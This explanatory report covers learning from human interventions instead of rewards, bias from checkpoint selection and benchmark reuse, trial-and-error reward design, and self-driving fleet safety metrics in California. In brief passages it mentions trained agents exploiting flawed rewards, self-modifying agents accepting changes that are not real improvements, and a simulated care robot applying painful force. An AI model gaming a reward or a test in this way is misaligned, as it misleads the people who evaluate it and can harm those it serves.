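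With fewer than 500 corrections from real people, ICoPro learned behaviour that the reward didn't describe. In the underwater game Seaquest, the labeller wanted the agent to rescue divers, which the reward doesn't properly credit. ICoPro's agent rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game, compared with 2.1 for an agent that only imitated the corrections and 1.9 for one trained on the reward alone with 46 times as many steps.

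In a simulated motorway experiment, the reward only penalised crashes. A car trained with this reward and human corrections learned to overtake at close to its top speed, and it crashed in 22% of episodes. A car trained to imitate the same corrections without the reward was slightly slower and crashed in 41%. A 22% crash rate is still poor, but the reward and the corrections clearly worked better together.

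The reward can also compensate for bad corrections. When Jiang and colleagues replaced up to a quarter of a simulated labeller's corrections with random actions, the agent still performed well. When half were random, the agent did much better than the labeller it was learning from. A designer with a rough but sensible reward may therefore do worse by withholding it completely.

### What the supervisors thought

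Peng and colleagues asked their five supervisors to rate each intervention method from 1 to 5. Compliance measured whether the agent did what the supervisor intended, and performance measured whether it learned quickly and solved the task. A higher stress score means the supervisor felt more relaxed. The last column gives the success rates in MetaDrive.

| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress | Success rate |
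|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.857 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.465 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.139 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.045 |

The performance ratings rank the four methods in the same order as success rate. This is some evidence that success rate tracks the supervisors' opinion when the differences are this large, but it isn't strong, because the supervisors were asked largely about whether the agent could complete the task, and they knew how the simulator defines success. The order in CARLA is also slightly different, with HG-DAgger ahead of HACO.

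In the stress ratings, supervisors found HACO more tiring than HG-DAgger, even though HACO succeeded more often. Peng and colleagues attribute much of the stress to jittery steering and sudden movements, which force the supervisor to react at once, so they removed random variation from PVP's actions. In CARLA, a version with random variation needed almost twice as much human control and succeeded on only 20% of trips.

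The supervisors rated only agents trained without the reward, so they never compared PVP with SAC, which trains on it. That comparison matters most for deciding whether to withhold a metric. The supervisors had also trained the agents themselves, so they were judging the experience of teaching as well as the driving. A passenger who had never held the controls might care less about how quickly the agent learned and more about how it brakes.

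### Robots without a reward

Designers can easily compute a reward in a simulator and choose whether to use it, but on a real robot, computing one may require extra sensors or a person to time the robot. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot without any reward or earlier training. They used a version of PVP that also directly imitates the human's actions. Each training session took about 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervised driving.

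In one task, the robot had to travel along a corridor using only camera and depth images. In the other, it had to follow a person from about four metres away. The team compared the results with those of a robot that had only imitated the same amount of human driving, and ran 20 trials for each test.

| Test | Imitation only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight along the corridor | 25% | 100% |
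| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following a person round a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

The imitating robot often got stuck facing a wall because the human had never driven into that position and so had never demonstrated how to get out. With interventions, the robot makes its own mistakes during training and the supervisor corrects them. The strongest practical argument for this approach is that it works where nobody has written a reward, and a human can prevent accidents while the robot learns.

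The tests still measured success rate. A robot passes the walking-person test if it moves on without a collision, even if the person had to jump aside. The team didn't train a comparison robot on a reward, and nobody rated how the robots behaved around people.

### Late and missed interventions

Without a metric, everything depends on the supervisor. Peng and colleagues derive a limit on how often behaviour that the human doesn't want occurs during training:

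Expected violations ≤ (κ + ε × ψ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here κ is the probability per step that the agent does something undesired and the human lets it pass. ε is the probability that the human's action is undesired, ψ is the share of steps under human control, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99, which gives less weight to violations later in an episode. If the human drives 37% of the time, makes a mistake on 2% of those steps and misses an error by the agent on 1% of all steps, the limit is (0.01 + 0.02 × 0.37) ÷ 0.01 = 1.74.

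As the agent improves and needs less help, ψ shrinks and the human's own driving errors matter less, so the errors the supervisor misses come to matter most. The limit applies only while the supervisor is present, not when the finished agent drives alone.

Peng and colleagues treat a step without an intervention as one that agrees with human preferences. But a supervisor may have other reasons for not intervening. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that the human expert in their driving experiments sometimes didn't react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the agent would recover. They expect these delays to get worse as the agent improves, because people begin to trust it. A supervisor would probably also tolerate many things a passenger dislikes, such as slightly jerky braking, because taking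 over is too much trouble.

A delay in the expert's intervention changes what the agent learns. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a robot veers off its path and the expert takes over just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees at the last moment, but not to stay on the path. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of interventions. It scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. Episodes ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

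Treating silence as approval can fail badly when interventions are late. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) treats situations well before an intervention as good ones. On a simulated motorway with delayed interventions, the EIL agent drove faster than all the other agents compared, and it crashed or left the road in every test. The HG-DAgger agent, whose method doesn't use silence as a training signal, crashed or left the road in 85% of tests. But on a roundabout, EIL completed as many trips as HG-DAgger and had somewhat fewer crashes and road departures, so the assumption isn't always harmful.

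Zhu and colleagues propose asking the expert afterwards how late each intervention came, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to an unavoidable crash. Their method uses the answers to learn which stretches of driving were worse, and trains the agent to avoid the actions that seem to have caused the trouble. On the motorway, this reduced the share of tests ending in a crash or off the road to 34%. At a busy junction, the agent completed about as many trips as HG-DAgger, with slightly fewer crashes.

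### Inexperienced and tired supervisors

The students in Peng and colleagues' study had practised with every control device and simulator beforehand. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan tested PVP with people who had little or no experience of MetaDrive. To imitate remote operation, they also added random delays to the controls and sped up the simulation. After 20,000 steps, PVP had a success rate of only 0.17. The participants rated the concentration it demanded at 4.5 out of 5 and their anxiety at 3.5.

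Xue and colleagues train a second agent to decide when to ask the human for help, so the human doesn't have to watch constantly. After each request, the human takes over for a few steps, indicates whether the request was justified, and compares the latest intervention with the one before. The driving agent receives a reward of −1 for the step before each request and 0 otherwise, and it never imitates the human. Because takeovers lower its reward, it has no incentive to provoke them.

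This raised the success rate to 0.40 and lowered the ratings for concentration and anxiety to 1.6 and 2.0. The human was involved in about 40% of the steps instead of all of them. But the agent still had nearly six collisions or road departures per test episode, so the remedy only partly made up for poor supervision.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) let the human decide when to take over but make the decision easier. Their software predicts where the car will be over the next second if it repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen. The supervisor can then see a collision coming and take over before it happens.

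The method also learns more from each takeover. It assumes that the human's action would have been better than the agent's in the current situation and in the next four predicted ones, and trains the policy on these comparisons:

Preference loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log π(human's action) − log π(agent's action)])

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to an action, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). The loss is 0.69 if both actions are equally likely and 0.58 if the human's action is ten times as likely as the other, so training shifts probability towards the human's choice. A separate term trains the policy to imitate the human's actions directly.

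With real supervisors in MetaDrive, this method reached a success rate of 0.76 after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.46 for PVP. The supervisors also drove for only 2,900 steps instead of 4,900. Since PVP reached 0.857 in the earlier study after four times as much training, the improvement is mainly in learning speed.

The comparisons are guesses about what the human supervisor would have wanted. If the supervisor steers left to avoid another car, steering left is probably still right a few tenths of a second later, but after a full second it might steer the agent's car into a barrier. Cai and colleagues got the best results with four predicted steps, and the agent did worse with longer predictions.

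### Tasks nobody can demonstrate

All the methods that copy a takeover need a human who can do the task, which Peng and colleagues list among PVP's limitations. Zhu and colleagues used real people for their driving experiments, but the simulated humanoid was too hard for a person to control, so a program decided when to intervene and what to do. The same problem would arise for any robot with many joints, or for a car that has to react faster than a human can.

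Correcting recordings is less demanding, because the labeller can pause to think and only has to know a better action for a single moment. When even that is too hard, people can watch two recordings and choose the better one. This takes the least effort per answer, but it requires many answers. Zhu and colleagues cite an early study that needed over 5,500 such choices to train one agent on an Atari game.

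## How a withheld metric still influences training

A metric left out of the reward can still influence training, because people can consult it in deciding when to take over from the agent, which version to keep and how to design the training method. They may therefore have optimised the agent for a metric that the learner had no access to.

### Supervisors who know the scoring rule

In the PVP study, Peng and colleagues told the supervisors how the simulator computes success rate and route completion. In their study of Predictive Preference Learning, Cai and colleagues told participants to put completing the task safely ahead of their personal driving preferences.

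Most of this influence is harmless, since a supervisor has to know where the car should go, and passengers want to arrive. The scoring rule matters where it differs from what the supervisor would otherwise want. In MetaDrive's safety tasks, a car that hits a traffic cone can still succeed, but one that leaves the road can't. A supervisor who knows this may watch the edge of the road more closely than the cones. The agent would then learn some of the rule's priorities from when the supervisor takes over.

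Neither study compared informed supervisors with uninformed ones, so the size of this effect is unknown. The PVP agent usually arrived but often crashed on the way. Such supervision might produce that record, but so could too little practice at avoiding obstacles.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Peng and colleagues tested each saved version of the policy, called a checkpoint, over "multiple runs" and reported the result of the best one.

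An invented example shows how this can inflate a score. Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 0.75, and tests each on 50 episodes, with independent results. The standard error of a single result is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 50) = 0.061

On average, the highest of 20 independent results lies about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

0.75 + 1.87 × 0.061 ≈ 0.86

The team would therefore expect to report a success rate of about 86% for an agent that succeeds on 75% of trips, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. With 500 episodes per checkpoint, the expected best result falls to 79%.

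Real checkpoints differ in quality, so part of the best-scoring checkpoint's lead comes from its being a better agent. In the PVP study, selection can't plausibly explain PVP's large lead over IWR, especially since the same selection rule applied to both. It could easily explain PVP's lead of about 0.04 over SAC. The test environments also differ in how informative they are. MetaDrive has 50 test scenes that the agent never trained on, while the test set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V has only one.

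Some robotics papers acknowledge the problem. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle wires, keeps the three checkpoints of each policy that most often reach the target, and warns that the resulting figures are optimistic. It also reports how often the robot inserts the wire, which it did not use for selection. But both figures come from the same trials, so luck in reaching the target probably raises the insertion rate too. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) selects one of six finalists by success on four tasks, with 100 scenarios each, and states that its confidence intervals do not correct for this choice. One later checkpoint succeeded in only three fewer of the 400 scenarios than the one selected.

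Selection can also determine a learning algorithm's settings. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) includes methods that only copy demonstrations and never receive a reward. For each method, search software tried many settings, tested the robot at ten points during training, and kept the settings with the highest average reward at any of those points. Each average came from only ten trials.

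Still, selection conveys far less information than a reward. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information about the test results, whereas a reward gives the learner a number at every step.

### Supervisors simulated by a network

Human supervisors are expensive, so researchers sometimes replace them with a neural network. Cai and colleagues used people for one comparison in MetaDrive. For the rest of their experiments, they used networks trained for 20 million steps with a form of PPO, which needs a reward. In MetaDrive, the network took over if the agent's predicted path included a crash, left the road or was too slow. In two robot-arm tasks, wiping a whiteboard and placing a ring over a peg, it took over when the total reward predicted for the next ten steps fell below a threshold. The learner never received this reward, but each takeover signaled that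 the predicted reward was low.

This affects the results for both robot-arm tasks, a second comparison in MetaDrive, and the tests of which parts of the method matter, but not the results with real supervisors. The table compares success rates in MetaDrive with each kind of supervisor. In Thrifty-DAgger and Ensemble-DAgger, the agent asks for help when it is unsure.

| Method | Human supervisor | Network as supervisor |
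|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| PVP | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IWR | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| HACO | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| EIL | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Supervisor driving alone | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Every method did better with the network, even though the network was the worse driver. Predictive Preference Learning also needed only 6,000 steps with the network, versus 10,000 in all the other cases. One likely reason is that a network never reacts late or gets tired. Another is that its takeover rule covers the same failures that lower the test score. The order of the methods barely changed, with only IWR and HACO swapping places, so the network was a reasonable stand-in for comparing methods but a poor guide to how well they work with people, particularly for HACO.

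In the mobile-robot study by Peng and colleagues, the simulated supervisor was also a network trained with PPO. It took over when it would have given the agent's action a probability below 0.05. The trigger used no predicted reward, but the network had learned from a reward which actions to prefer. This affects only the study's simulation results, because people supervised the real robots. The original PVP study used human supervisors throughout.

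### Designers who adjust the reward by trial and error

A designer who keeps changing a reward until the success rate improves also lets the metric shape the agent. Knox and colleagues found this practice in all eight driving papers whose authors described their process. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then observed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, as they designed rewards.

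The task was a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The metric was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent wasn't hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Those whose agents scored in the top ten on the metric earned a $10 bonus.

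Participants tried about four rewards on average. Nearly all (97%) added hints to the reward, such as points for not being thirsty, although the algorithms could have learned from the metric alone. For 53% of participants, the final reward didn't encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the game, an agent that maximised the reward would not maximise the metric. One participant gave 0.3 points for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. The best strategy under that reward was to stay at the water and keep drinking. Like 83% of the participants, this person had ranked the four states by how good they seemed. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

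Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. They retrained agents on each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of 22 participants (68%), at least one discarded reward clearly beat the final one under at least one algorithm. In one case, the final reward led to a total score of 1,031, and a discarded one to 138,092. This test is somewhat harsh, because a final reward that was better under the other two algorithms would still fail it. But a larger computation also suggests that rewards can be overfitted. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the resulting agents did on the metric. When they changed how strongly the algorithm discounts future rewards and ranked them again, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07.

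The metric therefore influences the agent through the designer, but unreliably. Although the participants were paid to optimise the metric, more than half wrote a reward that did not match it. The evidence comes from one simple game, though, and designers with weeks to work might catch more of their mistakes.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it and revises it. "Supervised" systems choose among reward functions by the agent's benchmark score. "Unsupervised" systems never receive that score, and some have a vision-language model rate images of the agent's behaviour instead. The paper introduces one system of each kind, identical except for how they rank the reward functions. The supervised one came first and the unsupervised one second among eight systems compared over 21 simulated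 tasks.

The benchmark score still shaped the unsupervised system. Its designers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped when one scored more than 0.2 above their starting point. The system kept its place in the ranking when they excluded those four tasks, so the design wasn't merely fitted to them.

Something similar may have happened in Predictive Preference Learning. The prediction length that Cai and colleagues use in MetaDrive is also the one with the highest test success rate. If they chose it for that reason, the test metric influenced even the experiment with human supervisors.

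### Repeated use of the same test

When many teams use one test for years, each published score can influence the next team's choices. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this as a slow leak of information, which can occur even if nobody outside sees the test data. Its example is ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

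In theory, such reuse should eventually inflate scores, but evidence from image recognition is fairly reassuring. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that when researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one and 11 to 14% on the other. Most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images rather than from overfitting to the old ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) adds that improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones.

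This reassurance may not extend to driving, because image test sets contain thousands of pictures while Bench2Drive has 220 routes. In the invented example, testing each of the 20 checkpoints on 10,000 episodes instead of 50 would lower the best checkpoint's expected score from 0.86 to 0.758.

More detailed feedback also makes overfitting easier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks that score several abilities. Richer feedback about trade-offs between the abilities led to larger gaps between leaderboard and true scores, and to more "false winners", which came first on the test set but not on held-out data. Driving benchmarks often publish separate figures for collisions, progress and comfort, so they may be vulnerable in the same way.

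Agents that modify themselves can reuse a test much faster than human researchers can. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports experiments in which up to 20.7% of the changes such agents accepted were not real improvements. A stricter statistical test reduced this to zero, and final performance stayed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

### Remedies and their costs

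The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of roads and test it once on another. In the invented example, choosing takes 1,000 episodes, and a final test on 500 new episodes would give an unbiased result with a standard error of 0.019. This is easy in MetaDrive, which can generate unlimited new roads. If the team changes the agent after seeing the result, it needs new roads for the next test.

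This is much harder on real robots. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) describes a robot competition in which each team could test on the real robot only a few times a day. One team therefore chose checkpoints by how accurately they predicted recorded actions. *RACE* (2026) explains that this method can mislead because a robot can recover from some errors while others ruin the task, and the average error doesn't separate the two. It proposes a score that uses recordings of successful runs and needs no new trials. On real robots, its rankings correlated positively with success.

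A separate test set corrects the reported number, but the team has still selected the agent for its success rate. To avoid that, the team has to choose the checkpoint by another measure or rule. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested keeping the checkpoint with the highest return under the agent's training reward. This was one of only four design choices, out of 30, that clearly improved the benchmark score. PVP has no reward, so its designers would need a different rule, such as always taking the last checkpoint, which might mean missing a better one.

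Designers can also evaluate a reward without training an agent on it. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flawed reward can look good when the trained agent exploits it, and a good one can look bad when training goes wrong. Its method generates a series of policies that should get steadily better and checks whether the reward ranks them in that order. The method requires examples of preferred behaviour and assumes these come from an optimal expert.

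Researchers could tell supervisors the destination and the traffic rules but not the scoring formula. This would be easy, though supervisors might guess the formula during practice, when they see which episodes count as successes. To measure the effect of knowing the formula, a study would have to choose at random which supervisors to tell. With five participants, as in the PVP study, only a very large effect would show up.

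Human ratings collected after training come closest to a measure that nobody has optimised, unless the raters also trained the agent, as they did in the PVP study. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors watched recordings and rated whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Nine of the 67 policies trained on humanoid tasks earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. No system, supervised or unsupervised, was consistently both successful and natural on the humanoid and care-robot tasks, so withholding the score from the search was not enough to achieve both.

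Such ratings take time, and raters don't always agree. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Raters also can't see force in a video, so researchers have to measure it separately. One simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. If a team uses the ratings to choose its next agent, it will need new ratings to evaluate that agent.

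## Evidence from self-driving cars on public roads

Companies that run self-driving cars on public roads track trips completed, crashes per mile, and how often a human takes over. Of these simple metrics, takeovers come closest to a human judgement of the driving. Training from interventions relies on takeovers and on the assumption that a supervisor who doesn't take over is satisfied.

### What California's takeover reports counted

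Until April 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their "disengagements" every year. The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety.

In 2016, nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements, none of which resulted in an accident, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo had 124 in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,100 miles. Since Waymo drove over 95% of all the miles, the other eight companies together averaged less than 14 miles per disengagement. In 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and its competitor Cruise averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020).

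The media used such figures to rank companies. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) warned against this because companies had considerable leeway in what they reported. For example, 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* points out that Apple reported every kind of disengagement for half a year, including ordinary software warnings, and that its numbers became much better once it counted only significant ones. Such differences in reporting could easily account for the 8% gap between Waymo and Cruise in 2019.

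Test drivers also take over when nothing is wrong. Companies tell them to do so at any sign of a safety risk, and often there is no real problem, according to 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, says drivers sometimes take over as a courtesy to other road users. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he also argues that the disengagement metric leads companies to test in easier places. That would be adversarial Goodhart, though Vogt had an interest in discrediting a metric that ranked Cruise.

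Test drivers sometimes take over out of courtesy, for example to let somebody merge. Including these cases makes the number of takeovers a worse measure of safety, but they are evidence about preferences because they show where the car was less considerate than a person would be.

The absence of a takeover is harder to interpret, because a test driver's job is to prevent accidents. Passengers in a driverless car and cyclists next to it can't take the wheel. California's disengagement reports also covered only cars under a testing permit. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in the state under a different permit, and it didn't have to report disengagements on those trips.

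### What replaced the reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished disengagement reports in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had complained about them for years. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes one chief executive calling them "woefully inadequate" as a signal of whether a car was ready for commercial use.

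The DMV's explanation describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule mentioned only failures and safety. If the regulator could read it so broadly, companies probably interpreted it differently from one another too.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, describes the new reports. Besides miles driven and crashes, companies must report three kinds of event.

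| Event | When it counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely |
| Hard braking (test cars only) | The car loses at least 3 m/s while braking at over 5 m/s² for half a second or more, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph |

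These events are easier to define than "safe operation", but they contain less information about preferences. A courtesy takeover no longer counts, and neither does braking at 4.5 m/s², which would fail NAVSIM's comfort check. Even the hardest braking doesn't count on a street with a 25 mph limit.

### A low crash rate and a freeway ban

Waymo reports that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports a larger difference for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

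Waymo did this analysis itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage is largest in Phoenix, according to Archer's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (2026).

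On 11 November 2026, the DMV nonetheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had just entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another had apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) adds that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones.

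After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including those outside California, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It then issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed before filing the recall. The other was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo was still working on a solution to the closed-lane problem and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The DMV's restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

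### Why both can be true

Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. All eleven happened after the period that Waymo's crash analysis covers. Including them would have barely changed the injury rate, because Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from any of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that each incident had a 10% chance of injuring somebody, a risk most people would consider unacceptable. Eleven incidents would then cause 1.1 injury crashes on average, raising Waymo's total of about 185 by only 0.6%. The chance that nobody was hurt in any of them would be 31% (0.9¹¹). Eleven harmless incidents are therefore weak evidence that driving into a work zone is safe, and the fleet-wide crash rate is almost useless for detecting the danger.

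California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the new rules, defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a "substantial likelihood" of severe injury if operations continue during an investigation. This definition concerns future harm from one kind of behaviour, while the crash rate averages past harm over all driving. The average also shows little about who bears the risk. A fleet that drives into road closures may put road workers in more danger, even if passengers and pedestrians elsewhere are much safer.

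The ban may not reduce injuries overall, because some people who can no longer take a Waymo on the freeway will drive themselves or hire a human driver. If Waymo's safety advantage on freeways is as large as its average advantage, this could cause more injuries than the ban prevents. But the 82% figure covers all roads together, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is on freeways.

People also care about traffic rules for reasons a crash rate doesn't capture. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and reported no collisions. In November 2026, the federal road safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Parents would presumably object to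 a car passing a stopped school bus even when no child was crossing, because they rely on every driver to stop.

The two cases show that a fleet can do well on its main safety metric while regulators find some of its driving unacceptable. Neither is evidence of reward hacking, since a car may enter a work zone or pass a school bus because its software doesn't recognise the situation, whatever reward its developers used.

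### Complaints about trips that ended safely

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. But according to the Assembly's paper, the cars "ultimately completed their trips" and returned to their depot, so those trips count as successes when measured by route completion.

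The new immobilisation reports would miss many stops of this kind because a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve or drive the car. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then continues by itself, or with advice from a remote assistant, wouldn't appear in the data.

In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described a series of emergency calls about driverless cars blocking traffic or driving erratically. The blockages lasted from minutes to hours. The authority thought the reported cases were probably only a fraction of incidents, since most were reported late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many people wouldn't call 911 about a stationary car. In August 2023, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet after several disruptive incidents, including cars blocking emergency responders.

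Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. But the DMV dropped a proposed requirement for a light showing firefighters and police outside the car whether the self-driving system is on. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected that such deletions "increase hazards to emergency response". The disagreement is about how the car communicates with people outside it, which neither crash rate nor route completion measures.

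### What riders and other road users think

The best evidence on riders and other road users comes from *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents who had encountered self-driving cars. In the survey, 82% of passengers trusted the cars to be safe, compared with 43 to 45% of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Malfunctions worried 45% of passengers and 63% of pedestrians and cyclists.

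Guirado and colleagues suggest that riding in the cars reduces people's concerns about the technology. But they surveyed each person only once, and people who distrust the cars are less likely to ride in them, which could also explain the gap between passengers and others. The overall trust figure of 61% also depends on the share of passengers in the sample, which was 46%. If it had been 10%, the same answers would have given an overall figure of about 48%. A company that surveys only its customers would therefore find much more favourable views than one that also surveys the people around its cars.

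Public opinion in San Francisco seems to have improved. *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), by the advocacy group GrowSF, reports that support for self-driving cars in the group's polling rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, and that supporters' most common reason was safe driving. This suggests that safety matters a great deal to people's preferences. A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters found that 42% considered the cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% were ambivalent, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Support was probably lower in this poll partly because it offered a middle option.

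Respondents didn't rate individual trips in any of these surveys. The results can't show whether riders prefer a faster trip to a smoother one, or whether a cyclist who distrusts the cars has had a bad experience with one.

### What companies disclose

Much of the detailed information about self-driving cars comes from the companies that run them. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Regulators later concluded that Cruise had been "less than truthful" and fined it, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

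California's new rules may provide evidence of bad driving that doesn't end in a crash. Police officers can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the data again depend on the company. The rules don't specify a penalty for a violation.

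To find out whether benchmark scores predict people's opinion of a fleet, researchers would need to know which software version drove each trip, how that version scored on the benchmark, and how riders and people nearby rated its driving. No public data link all three. The ratings in Waymo's dataset are for possible paths in recorded scenes, not rides customers took.
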